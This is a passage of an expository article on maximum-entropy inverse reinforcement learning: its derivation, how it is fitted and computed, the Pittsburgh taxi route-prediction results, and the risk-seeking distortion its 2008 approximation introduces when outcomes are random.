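# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and its treatment of system dynamics

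## Inferring rewards from behaviour before 2008

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour, such as a taxi driver's routes across a city. The goals are expressed as a reward function, which gives every situation a number. IRL looks for a reward function under which the driver's routes make sense as an attempt to collect a high total. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, with an engineer writing the reward function and a computer searching for behaviour that scores well. Maximum-entropy IRL, which four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2008, is one of the best-known IRL methods. Its formula is exact when every action has one certain outcome and approximate when outcomes are partly random.

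Control engineers were the first to study how to infer rewards from behaviour. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the problem to Kalman, who posed it in 1964 as "inverse optimal control" and solved it for systems with a one-dimensional input. Russell restated it for computer science in 1998. His version, as reproduced in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the physical environment. This assumes that the observer already knows how the environment responds to actions and has only the reward function left to infer.

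### Decision processes on a small map

IRL researchers usually describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has states, actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward function, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), which give the probability of reaching each next state s' after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The transition probabilities make up the dynamics, which are deterministic if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and stochastic otherwise. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a deterministic MDP, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions.

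In a simple example, a driver starts at s0 and can take one of two roads. The detour goes through s1 and always reaches the town, s2. The shortcut crosses a bridge that is open with probability 1/2. If the bridge is open, the driver reaches s2, and if it is closed, the driver ends up in a queue, s3. The trip ends at s2 or s3.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to end, and its probability is a product of two kinds of factor, as Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it out:

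p(τ) = P(s0) · ∏ π(a_t|s_t) · P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

A driver who takes the shortcut one time in four therefore produces the trajectory through s1 with probability 3/4, the lucky shortcut with probability 1/8 and the unlucky one with probability 1/8. The driver chooses how often to take the shortcut, but the bridge determines the even split between its two outcomes, which no policy can change.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Most early work also assumes that the reward is linear in some features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of measurements of the state and w is a list of weights. In highway driving, a feature might record whether the car has just hit another or whether it is in the middle lane. On the small map, the three features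 mark visits to s1, s2 and s3, with weights w1, w2 and w3. For the driver above, the feature expectations, which are the average totals of each feature along a trajectory, are (3/4, 7/8, 1/8).

### Too many rewards fit

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They also identified its main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. Any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, which always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because that reward makes all policies equally good.

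Suppose the driver always takes the detour. The detour's return is w1 + w2, and the shortcut's expected return is (w2 + w3)/2, so the detour is optimal whenever 2·w1 + w2 ≥ w3. All-zero weights satisfy this condition, as do (−0.4, 1, 0), a driver who wants to reach town and finds the detour tedious; (0, 0, −5), a driver who cares only about avoiding the queue; and (3, 0, 0), a driver who likes the scenery at s1. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of slides on the 2000 paper, derives the general condition from the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for the value of a state. In every state, the average value of what follows the observed action must be at least as high as for any other action. Values are linear in the rewards, so these conditions are linear inequalities, and all-zero rewards satisfy every one.

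This ambiguity matters little for predicting the same driver on the same roads, but it matters a great deal when the dynamics change. One can often copy behaviour directly, without any reward, and the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it remains useful after changes that ruin a copied policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a change in the noise levels of the transition function, which is likely to make the learned policy unusable but leaves the reward function as good as before. If the town repairs the bridge so that the shortcut always reaches s2, the driver with weights (−0.4, 1, 0) switches to the shortcut, the driver who loves scenery stays on the detour, and the driver who fears only the queue no longer prefers either route. Rewards that were indistinguishable under the old dynamics therefore give three different predictions under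 the new ones.

Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note, so choosing among the candidates requires a further rule. Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which a linear program can find. Instead of choosing one reward, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) computed a probability distribution over reward functions from prior knowledge and the expert's actions.

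### Matching features instead of recovering the reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way round the difficulty. Someone who wants a machine to drive as well as the expert may not need the expert's reward at all. Write μ(π) for the feature expectations of policy π and μ_E for the expert's. If the reward is linear, then

expected return of π = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π),

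so μ(π) = μ_E implies w·μ(π) = w·μ_E, whatever w may be.

A policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same return under the true reward, even if that reward is unknown. If its feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's and the reward's weight vector has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. The argument does not require the expert to be optimal.

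Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin falls below ε. A mixture of the collected policies, which picks one at random at the start of each trajectory and follows it throughout, then has feature expectations close to μ_E. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds and demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, not the number of states. They tested the method on a 128 by 128 grid in which each move failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. The method can in principle handle such randomness because it obtains each policy's feature expectations by running the policy in the actual process, where moves can fail.

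Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the weights their method finds need not be the expert's. Matching feature expectations also leaves the behaviour ambiguous. Suppose the record of the driver who takes the shortcut one morning in four gives only totals for Monday and Tuesday together, which average half a shortcut. Every deterministic policy for the two mornings has zero, one or two shortcuts, so only a mixture of policies can match. The imitator could choose once for both mornings, taking the detour on both with probability 3/4 and the shortcut on both with probability 1/4. It could take the detour every Monday and the shortcut on half of all Tuesdays. Or it could choose independently each morning, taking the shortcut with probability 1/4. All three mixtures have the same feature expectations but describe different behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2008 that many mixtures satisfy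 the matching condition when the demonstrations are suboptimal, and that Abbeel and Ng offer no method of choosing among them.

### Planning with a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, raised a different objection to feature matching. Matching feature expectations means being near-optimal for every linear reward at once, which is a strong requirement, and it assumes that the expert is solving an MDP. They wanted only to reproduce demonstrated routes on new maps with new starts and goals, and they took no position on whether any true reward underlay those routes.

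Their method looks for small weights w that satisfy, for each demonstration,

w·f(demonstrated) + slack ≥ max over alternatives y of [ w·f(y) + L(y) ],

where f is the vector of expected feature counts and L(y) is a loss that grows as y departs from the demonstration. For route planning L might count the places that the planner visits and the teacher did not. The demonstrated route has to win, and it has to win by more against bad alternatives than against near copies. The slack permits violations at a price. All-zero weights are no longer a free solution, since with w = 0 the slack must cover the largest loss by itself. In one experiment Ratliff and colleagues trained the method on a single example path over a satellite image. An example that followed the road produced road-following on a different part of the map; an example that kept to the trees produced a planner that hid in them.

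The method works less well when the demonstrator is inconsistent. Ziebart and colleagues say that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, either because people are imperfect or because the model leaves out part of what they respond to. The driver at s0, for example, took the detour three times and the shortcut once, with a loss of 1 for choosing the wrong road. The three detours require the detour to be worth at least 1 more than the shortcut, and the one shortcut requires the reverse. Slack lets the method violate these requirements at a penalty. If the penalty is linear, and one ignores the preference for small weights, the total penalty is lowest when the detour is worth exactly 1 more than the shortcut. The result would be the same for a driver who took the detour 99 times in 100. With a squared penalty, which Ratliff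 and colleagues used in their experiments, the gap is 0.5 for the first driver and 0.98 for the second, so it depends to some extent on the frequencies. Neither version converts the gap into a probability that the driver will take the shortcut tomorrow. This matters little for a robot that needs one good route, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to predict people.

### Entropy and the least committed guess

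Feature matching lacks a rule for choosing among the distributions that fit, and statistics had one to offer. It rests on a measure of uncertainty. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

For two outcomes it is zero when one of them is certain and largest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.693, when both have probability 1/2. The driver who chooses the detour with probability 3/4 has an entropy of 0.562. A companion quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

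KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from q is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance because it isn't symmetric. With p = (3/4, 1/4) and q = (1/2, 1/2) it is 0.131, but swapping p and q gives 0.144. It is infinite if q assigns zero probability to an outcome that has positive probability under p.

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed that when partial knowledge leaves many distributions open, one should adopt the one with the highest entropy, which he described as "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". If the partial knowledge consists of the averages of some features φ(x), the answer has a fixed form:

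g(x) = exp(w·φ(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all outcomes and w takes whatever value makes the averages come out right. The KL divergence gives a short proof. Since ln g(x) is linear in the features, its average is the same under g and under any other p with the required averages, and that common average is −H(g). Hence KL(p‖g) = H(g) − H(p). The left side is never negative, so no such p has higher entropy than g.

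If we consider only the driver's choices on the two mornings and require an average of half a shortcut per pair, maximising entropy gives each shortcut a weight of −ln 3. Two detours then have probability 9/16, each mixed pair 3/16 and two shortcuts 1/16. These probabilities match a driver who chooses independently each morning, and their entropy is 1.125. The entropy is lower for the imitator who tosses one coin for both days (0.562) and the one with a habit about Tuesdays (0.693), because both add a pattern that the averages don't require.

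Gleave and Toyer use a game to justify preferring a lack of pattern. A forecaster announces a distribution, an adversary picks the true one from among those with the right averages, and the forecaster incurs the log loss, −ln of the probability announced for the outcome that occurs. If the forecaster announces g, the expected loss is H(g) whatever the adversary does, by the same argument as before. If the forecaster announces some other f, the adversary can choose g and raise the expected loss to H(g) + KL(g‖f). So g has the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the two-morning example, its expected loss is 1.125 against any admissible driver, while the one-coin forecast has an infinite expected loss against a driver who ever mixes the two roads. The guarantee depends on the averages being accurate, and in practice they come from a finite number of demonstrations.

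The result of maximum entropy also depends on which set of outcomes it is applied to. For behaviour, these could be single choices, policies or whole trajectories; Ziebart and colleagues used whole trajectories. On the small map, with no constraints on averages, maximum entropy over the driver's two choices gives each road probability 1/2. Over the three trajectories, it gives each one probability 1/3, so the shortcut gets 2/3 only because it can end in two ways.

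## The 2008 model when every action has one outcome

If every action has one outcome, each plan leads to exactly one trajectory, and a driver can produce any probability distribution over trajectories by choosing among plans at random. For example, once the town has repaired the bridge, the only trajectories left on the small map are the detour through s1 and the shortcut straight to s2. A model of the driver is then a pair of probabilities, one for each trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues applied Jaynes's principle to such distributions over trajectories.

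### From feature counts to reward weights

Let f(τ) be the total of each feature along trajectory τ, and let f̃ be the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The task is to find the probabilities P(τ) that

maximise −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ), subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1.

The standard tool is the method of Lagrange multipliers, which adds each constraint to the objective after multiplying it by an unknown number. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof along these lines. With one multiplier per feature, collected in a vector θ, and another multiplier λ for the total probability, the new objective is

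Λ = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ) + θ·(Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̃) + λ(Σ P(τ) − 1).

At the maximum, a small change in any single P(τ) leaves Λ unchanged, so its derivative is zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0, and therefore P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) · exp(λ − 1).

The second factor is the same for every trajectory. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, it has to be 1/Z(θ), where Z(θ) is known as the partition function:

P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ')).

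This derivation does not involve goals. The multipliers are introduced to enforce the averages, and each one gives the rate at which the highest attainable entropy falls as the required average of its feature rises. They can be read as reward weights because the exponent θ·f(τ) has the form of a total linear reward. On this reading, two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72. Gleave and Toyer call the reading "(somewhat) justified" because the recursion for computing the model's action probabilities resembles the one for ordinary optimal planning.

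This reading assumes that people choose better routes more often but don't always choose the best one. It also gives the reward a scale. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change what a perfect optimiser does, but in this model it makes the best route far more probable relative to the others. A large weight can therefore mean either that drivers care a lot about a feature or that they behave very consistently, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to tell which.

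### Fitting the weights

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but leaves θ to be found. One can choose θ to make the averages match, or one can choose it to make the demonstrations as probable as possible, which is the method of maximum likelihood. The two give the same answer. The average log probability of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ).

Differentiating ln Z(θ) gives Σ f(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), which is the model's own average of the features. Hence

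∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(τ) f(τ),

or the demonstrated feature counts minus the expected ones. A fitting program raises the weight of any feature that the model produces too rarely and lowers the weight of any that it produces too often. When it can make no further improvement, the counts match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal return applies. The second derivative of L is minus the covariance of the features, which is never positive in any direction. The program therefore cannot get stuck on a false peak.

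On the repaired map, suppose the driver still takes the detour three times in four. A single feature has value 1 for the detour, which visits s1, and 0 for the shortcut. The model's probability of the detour is e^θ/(1 + e^θ). At θ = 0 this is 1/2 and the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so θ should rise. At θ = 2 the probability is 0.88 and the gradient is −0.13, so θ should fall. The gradient is zero when e^θ = 3, or θ = ln 3, about 1.10.

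A driver who took the detour 99 times in 100 would get θ = ln 99, about 4.60. Maximum margin planning with a linear penalty gave these two drivers the same gap of 1. The all-zero reward now predicts an even split, so it fits only a driver whose choices split evenly.

The reward is still partly ambiguous. Both routes end at s2, so a weight on s2 multiplies both exponentials by the same factor, which cancels out, and any value of the weight fits equally well. Snoswell and colleagues write that the maximum-entropy formulation leads to a unique reward solution, but this is true only if no combination of features has the same total on every trajectory.

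If a driver never takes the shortcut, the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows, so no finite weight is best. The usual remedy is to allow for uncertainty in averages from a finite sample. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result by Dudík and Schapire that allowing some tolerance in each average is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of its weight. With a tolerance of 0.05, this driver gets a weight of ln 19, about 2.94, and the three-in-four driver gets 0.85 instead of 1.10. The sample needed to keep the errors in the averages small grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. In their experiments, Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, which restrains the weights in a similar way.

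### Computing the expected counts

Each step of the fit requires the model's expected feature counts, but computing them by listing every trajectory soon becomes impossible. With a choice of two roads at each of 30 successive junctions, there are over a billion possible routes, although there are only 60 roads. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the routes by working backwards from the end of the trip and then forwards from the start, as in the forward-backward algorithm for sequence models.

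Suppose a driver is going from A to B. One road leads directly to B and has a reward of −2. Another leads to a junction C and has a reward of −1, and from C two different roads lead to B, each with a reward of −1. All three routes therefore have a total reward of −2.

The backward pass gives each place a partition value, the sum of the weights of all the ways to finish the trip from there. It starts with Z(B) = 1 at the destination. For each action it multiplies the exponential of the immediate reward by the partition value of the next place, and it then adds up the actions:

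Z(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · Z(s') and Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a).

At C this gives 2e⁻¹, about 0.736. At A, the road to C contributes e⁻¹ · 2e⁻¹ = 0.271 and the direct road contributes e⁻² = 0.135, for a total of 0.406.

The action probabilities are P(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s). The driver at A heads for C with probability 2/3 and takes the direct road with probability 1/3. At C, the driver takes each of the two roads with probability 1/2.

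The forward pass starts with one visit to A and sends it down the roads in these proportions, which gives 2/3 of an expected visit to C and one to B. Multiplying each place's expected visits by its features and summing over all places gives the expected feature counts for the gradient. If features belong to roads instead, the same calculation uses the expected number of times the driver takes each road.

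Multiplying these local action probabilities along any route gives exactly the formula for whole trajectories. Each action contributes a factor exp(r)·Z(s')/Z(s). Every intermediate partition value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and leave exp(total reward)/Z(A). This cancellation requires each action to have a single known next state. Gleave and Toyer prove a version with discounting, in which the later causal-entropy model reduces to the 2008 formula when the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic.

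When a road network contains loops, the partition function Z can be infinite even if every reward is negative, because a driver can go round a loop any number of times. Suppose a junction has an exit and two loops that return to it, and each circuit has a reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n circuits, each with a weight proportional to e^(−0.5n), so the combined weight grows by a factor of 2e^(−0.5), about 1.21, with every extra circuit, and Z is infinite. With a reward of −1 per circuit, the factor is 0.74 and Z is finite. Ziebart and colleagues point out that limiting trajectory length or discounting rewards keeps Z finite, and that reward weights fitted to demonstrations that all reach their destination must also give a finite Z.

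Their published algorithm approximates an unlimited horizon with a large fixed number of steps and starts the backward pass with a value of 1 at every state. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same taxi data, sets the starting value to 1 only at the destination, as in the example above. Snoswell and colleagues later showed that the first version computes the expected counts only approximately, and supplied an exact replacement.

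### Choosing routes or choosing turns

Earlier probabilistic methods modelled each action separately. In Ramachandran and Amir's work, for instance, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)), where Q* is the return from taking the action and then behaving optimally. Such a model accounts for only the best continuation after each action, while the trajectory model sums over all continuations.

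Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, and the map above has the same structure. The trajectory model gives each route probability 1/3. In the action-based model, the best continuation from A is worth −2 on either road, so each road gets 1/2. The road to C then splits in two, so the direct route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. If all three routes leave B by separate roads, the action-based model gives each route 1/3 on the way back, even though the roads are the same.

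The error can even make the worst route the most probable. If the cost of the direct road rises to 2.2, it becomes the worst of the three routes, but the action-based model still gives it a probability of 45 per cent, against 27.5 per cent for each of the others. The trajectory model gives it 29 per cent, against 35.5 per cent for each of the others.

Researchers on sequence labelling call this effect label bias. The probability assigned to one branch is divided only among the paths that continue from it, without comparison to paths on other branches, so routes through regions with many junctions receive less probability. These researchers had introduced conditional random fields, models that normalise over a whole sequence at once, partly to avoid this effect. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues observe in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the 2008 model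 is itself a conditional random field when the dynamics are deterministic. They add that fitting the action-based model can end at a local maximum that is not the global one.

The example doesn't show which model forecasts drivers better. If the two roads from C differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver at A may see just two options and choose each half the time. If there were ten near-identical roads from C instead of two, all with the same reward, the trajectory model would give a probability of 10/11 that the driver goes to C, while the action-based model would still give 1/2. Counting whole routes removes the penalty for branching, but it makes the forecast depend on how finely the map divides similar routes.

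### The Pittsburgh taxi study

The main test of the 2008 model used GPS data that Ziebart and colleagues collected over 12 weeks from 25 Pittsburgh Yellow Cab drivers, whose experience in the city ranged from one month to 40 years. The data covered over 100,000 miles and more than 3,000 hours of driving. The team fitted the GPS positions to their map of the city's roads and used stopping times to divide them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular. They trained the model on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested it on the other 7,403.

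Ziebart and colleagues had good reason to expect people to choose different routes. They also asked 21 students for their preferred route between two familiar places under six sets of conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. No route was the favourite of more than eight students under any set of conditions. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes between the same two places.

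For the 2008 comparison, the reward depended on 22 features of a route: the miles on each type of road, in each speed category and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The weights on these features were the same for every trip, whatever its destination, so the team could learn one set from all the drivers' trips. Each model received the start and end of a test trip and predicted the route between them.

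Ziebart and colleagues compared five predictors. The time-based predictor used road speeds to choose the fastest route. The second was Ratliff and colleagues' maximum margin planning. Two more came from the action-based model, one predicting the model's most probable route and the other, in the row marked "costs", predicting the lowest-cost route under its learned weights.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched | Average log probability |
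|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time-based | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action-based | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based (costs) | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Ziebart and colleagues report that the MaxEnt model's improvements were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level on every measure. The improvements over the best rival were modest, at about one percentage point more distance matched and 2.2 points more trips closely matched, or some 165 of 7,403. Most of the gain over the time-based predictor came from learning drivers' preferences, which the other learned models also did.

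The gap in log probability looks larger. If the logarithms are natural, the MaxEnt model gave a typical route a probability of about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action-based model. It is unclear which trips these figures cover, because Ziebart and colleagues describe them as training trips in the text but as withheld trips in the table's caption. They also fitted their model within a fixed class of reasonably good routes to save time and limit loops. If they evaluated it within that class too, part of the gain comes from spreading probability over fewer routes.

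The model's probabilities also make it possible to guess where a driver is going. If the driver has travelled from A to B, Bayes' theorem gives

P(destination | route so far) ∝ P(destination) · Z(B to destination) / Z(A to destination).

The ratio is high for destinations the driver has moved closer to and low for those the route has made harder to reach. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 1,881 withheld trips. After the first 10 per cent of a trip, their guesses were on average 6.70 km from the true destination, against 7.74 km for the best version of Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes. At 60 per cent of the trip, Predestination was slightly better, at 4.46 km against 4.70 km.

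The same paper also reports a stronger route-prediction result, with 82.6 per cent of distance matched and 61.0 per cent of trips matched at the 90 per cent level. This model added the time of day, traffic reports and a separate feature for every road segment. It was also trained on 80 per cent of the trips instead of 20, so the increase cannot be attributed to the extra features alone.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. On taxi data from Porto, Snoswell and colleagues found that the 2008 algorithm predicted routes less well than choosing the shortest one, whereas their exact version did better than both. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extended classic IRL methods to networks with hundreds of millions of states and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide. Its method lets engineers balance the lower computational demands of deterministic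 planners against the greater robustness of stochastic policies.

In the Pittsburgh study, a driver who turns left at a junction always reaches the road on the left. Chance in real journeys mostly affects how long each road takes. Ziebart and colleagues explain that they included the expected duration in a road's cost and left the random variation out of the states. The network was therefore deterministic by construction, so the results do not test the approximation that the 2008 paper proposes for actions with random outcomes.

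## The 2008 formula for random outcomes and what it leaves out

When outcomes are random, a plan no longer fixes a trajectory, so the deterministic formula has to account for chance. For example, a driver who takes the shortcut while the bridge is unreliable doesn't know whether the trip will end in town or in the queue. Ziebart and colleagues account for chance in their formulas 3 and 4. They say in the introduction that their treatment of random outcomes relies on "an additional simplifying assumption" to keep the computation tractable.

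### Drawing every outcome in advance

Equation 3 begins with a thought experiment. Before the trip starts, someone draws a next state for every action in every state. The complete list of results is an outcome sample, o. Once o is fixed, each action has one result and the deterministic formula applies to the trajectories that agree with o. Equation 3 averages over all the samples:

P(τ) = Σ_o P(o) · I(τ, o) · exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ, o).

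Here I(τ, o) is 1 if the trajectory τ agrees with the sample o and 0 otherwise, and Z(θ, o) sums only over trajectories that agree with o.

The small map has two outcome samples, bridge open and bridge closed, each with probability 1/2. Gleave and Toyer use a map of the same shape, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, with a reward of 1 at s2 and −100 at s3. This example also assumes a reward of 0 at s1 and no discounting. The figures for this map are hand calculations for illustration, not published results. If the bridge is open, the detour and the shortcut both have a total reward of 1, so each gets probability 1/2. If it is closed, the shortcut has a reward of −100 and the detour gets practically all the probability. Averaging the two cases gives the detour about 3/4 and the shortcut about 1/4, and almost every shortcut ends in town because the shortcut has almost no probability when the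 bridge is closed.

These numbers would fit a driver who hears on the radio, before leaving, whether the bridge is open. A driver without this information cannot behave this way, because half of the shortcuts must end in the queue. For that driver, the shortcut's expected return is (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5, compared with 1 for the detour. Equation 3 therefore gives the agent foresight even before any approximation.

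Ziebart and colleagues call Equation 3 generally intractable. A grid of 25 cells with four actions per cell and two possible results per action has 2¹⁰⁰ outcome samples, or about 10³⁰.

### From Equation 3 to Equation 4

Ziebart and colleagues make two assumptions to get a usable formula. They assume that the randomness of transitions has a limited effect on behaviour, and that the partition function is the same for every outcome sample. If Z(θ, o) doesn't depend on o, it can move outside the sum, along with exp(θ·f(τ)). What remains inside is the total probability of the samples that agree with τ. If each step has its own independent draw, this is the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory:

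P(τ) ≈ [exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ)] · ∏ P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t).

This is Equation 4. The algebra uses only the assumption about the partition function. The assumption about behaviour is perhaps best read as a reason to hope the error will be small, but the 2008 paper gives no bound on it.

On the small map, the partition function is 2e (about 5.44) if the bridge is open and about e (2.72) if it is closed, so it is not constant. Equation 4 gives the detour a weight of e, the lucky shortcut e/2 and the unlucky shortcut e⁻¹⁰⁰/2. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and almost zero.

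| | Detour | Shortcut to s2 | Shortcut to s3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equation 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | about 0 |
| Equation 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | about 0 |
| Any real policy taking the shortcut with probability p | 1 − p | p/2 | p/2 |

The Z in Equation 4 is the average of Z(θ, o) over the outcome samples, so Equation 4 equals Equation 3 with each sample's probability multiplied by its own partition function and then rescaled. An open bridge has twice the partition function of a closed one, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which accounts for the step from 1/4 to 1/3. Under both equations the driver knows in advance whether the bridge will be open, but Equation 4 also shifts the odds in the driver's favour.

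With discounting, the risky shortcut can even become more probable than the detour. Gleave and Toyer point out that this happens when the discount factor γ is small enough, although the detour always has the higher expected return. If the reward comes with the step into s2, the detour earns it one step later and has a weight of e^γ, while the lucky shortcut has a weight of e/2. The shortcut is then more probable whenever γ is below 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31.

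### Three meanings of "ignoring the dynamics"

Equation 4 gives positive weight only to feasible trajectories. For example, no road leads from s1 to s3, so a trajectory containing that step has a transition probability of zero and therefore a weight of zero. The statement that the 2008 model ignores the dynamics is ambiguous, and it is false if it means that the model gives weight to impossible trajectories. Some later formulations do sum over impossible trajectories, but this departs from the 2008 formula.

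The published algorithm needs the transition probabilities as an input and uses them in both its backward and forward passes. Someone who has recordings of drivers but no model of the bridge cannot run it. The phrase could also be read to mean that the method works without knowing the dynamics, which is false for this algorithm.

The criticism does apply to Equation 4 if "ignoring the dynamics" means describing a distribution over trajectories that no policy could produce, even though each trajectory is feasible. Under any policy, shortcuts lead to s2 and s3 equally often, as the last row of the table shows, but Equation 4 assigns nearly all of the shortcut probability to s2.

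Gleave and Toyer express the problem in units of reward. Moving the transition probabilities into the exponent turns the weight of a trajectory into

exp(total reward + Σ ln P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)).

A transition with probability P thus acts like a penalty of −ln P, which a high enough reward can outweigh. The penalty is 0.69 for a one-in-two chance and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million chance. In reality, no policy can give a trajectory containing that transition a probability above P, however high its reward.

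If a lottery ticket costs 1 unit of reward and pays 20 units one time in a million, Equation 4 gives staying at home a weight of 1, buying and losing a weight of about 0.37, and buying and winning a weight of e¹⁹/10⁶, or about 178. The probability of buying a ticket and winning is therefore 99 per cent under Equation 4, although even someone who always buys a ticket wins only one time in a million.

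### The risk-seeking backup

The algorithm produces the same distortion one step at a time. Its backward pass computes partition values, as in the deterministic case, but it now averages over next states:

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s)) · Σ P(s'|s,a) Z(s') and Z(s) = Σ Z(s,a),

where the second sum runs over the actions. Define V(s) = ln Z(s) and Q(s,a) = ln Z(s,a). Taking logarithms gives

Q(s,a) = r(s) + ln E[exp V(s')] and V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s,a).

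V is the soft value, in which a log-sum-exp over actions replaces the maximum in ordinary planning. The algorithm chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)), which allows for imperfect drivers. The problem is how it treats chance. A planner that maximizes expected return would add the average value of the next state, E[V(s')], but this backup averages exp(V(s')) and then takes the logarithm.

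The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. Hence

ln E[exp V(s')] ≥ E[V(s')],

with equality only when every possible next state has the same value. A gamble therefore always gets more credit than its average value would earn.

If the values differ only a little, the size of the extra credit is easy to find. Write V = m + d, where m is the mean and d the deviation from it. The average of exp(d) is about 1 + Var(V)/2, and ln(1 + x) is about x for small x, so

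ln E[exp V(s')] ≈ E[V(s')] + Var(V(s'))/2.

For an action that leads to values of 0 and 1 with equal probability, the approximation gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, and the exact figure is 0.620. If two actions have the same average value, the one with the wider spread gets the higher Q.

The expansion fails for large gambles. The values after the shortcut are 1 and −100, with a variance of about 2,550, so the expansion would give the shortcut a value above 1,200, while the exact value is 0.31. The average of the exponentials is at least P(best)·exp(V(best)), so the backup is never lower than V(best) + ln P(best), which for the shortcut is 1 − 0.69. When the chances are even, a possible bad outcome can therefore lower an action's value to at most 0.69 below that of its good outcome, and replacing −100 with −1,000 would make no visible difference.

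The distortion also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all the values after a gamble by c multiplies their average by c but the variance term by c². When c is very large, the backup approaches the value of the best possible outcome. Large weights, which in the deterministic model represent drivers who choose the best route very consistently, therefore represent drivers who expect the best possible outcome when outcomes are random.

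### Tilted transitions

The backup also gives the outcome probabilities that Equation 4 implies. All the continuations from s' have a combined weight of exp V(s'), so after action a in state s, the next state has probability

P̃(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,a) · exp V(s') / E[exp V(s')].

These are the tilted transitions, which overstate the probability of outcomes with good prospects and understate that of outcomes with poor prospects. On the small map, the tilted probability that the bridge is open is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰¹), which differs from 1 only in the 44th decimal place. The tilt disappears if an action has only one outcome or if all its outcomes have the same value.

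Multiplying the action probabilities by the tilted transitions recovers Equation 4. For one step,

exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) · P̃(s'|s,a) = exp(r(s)) · P(s'|s,a) · exp(V(s') − V(s)).

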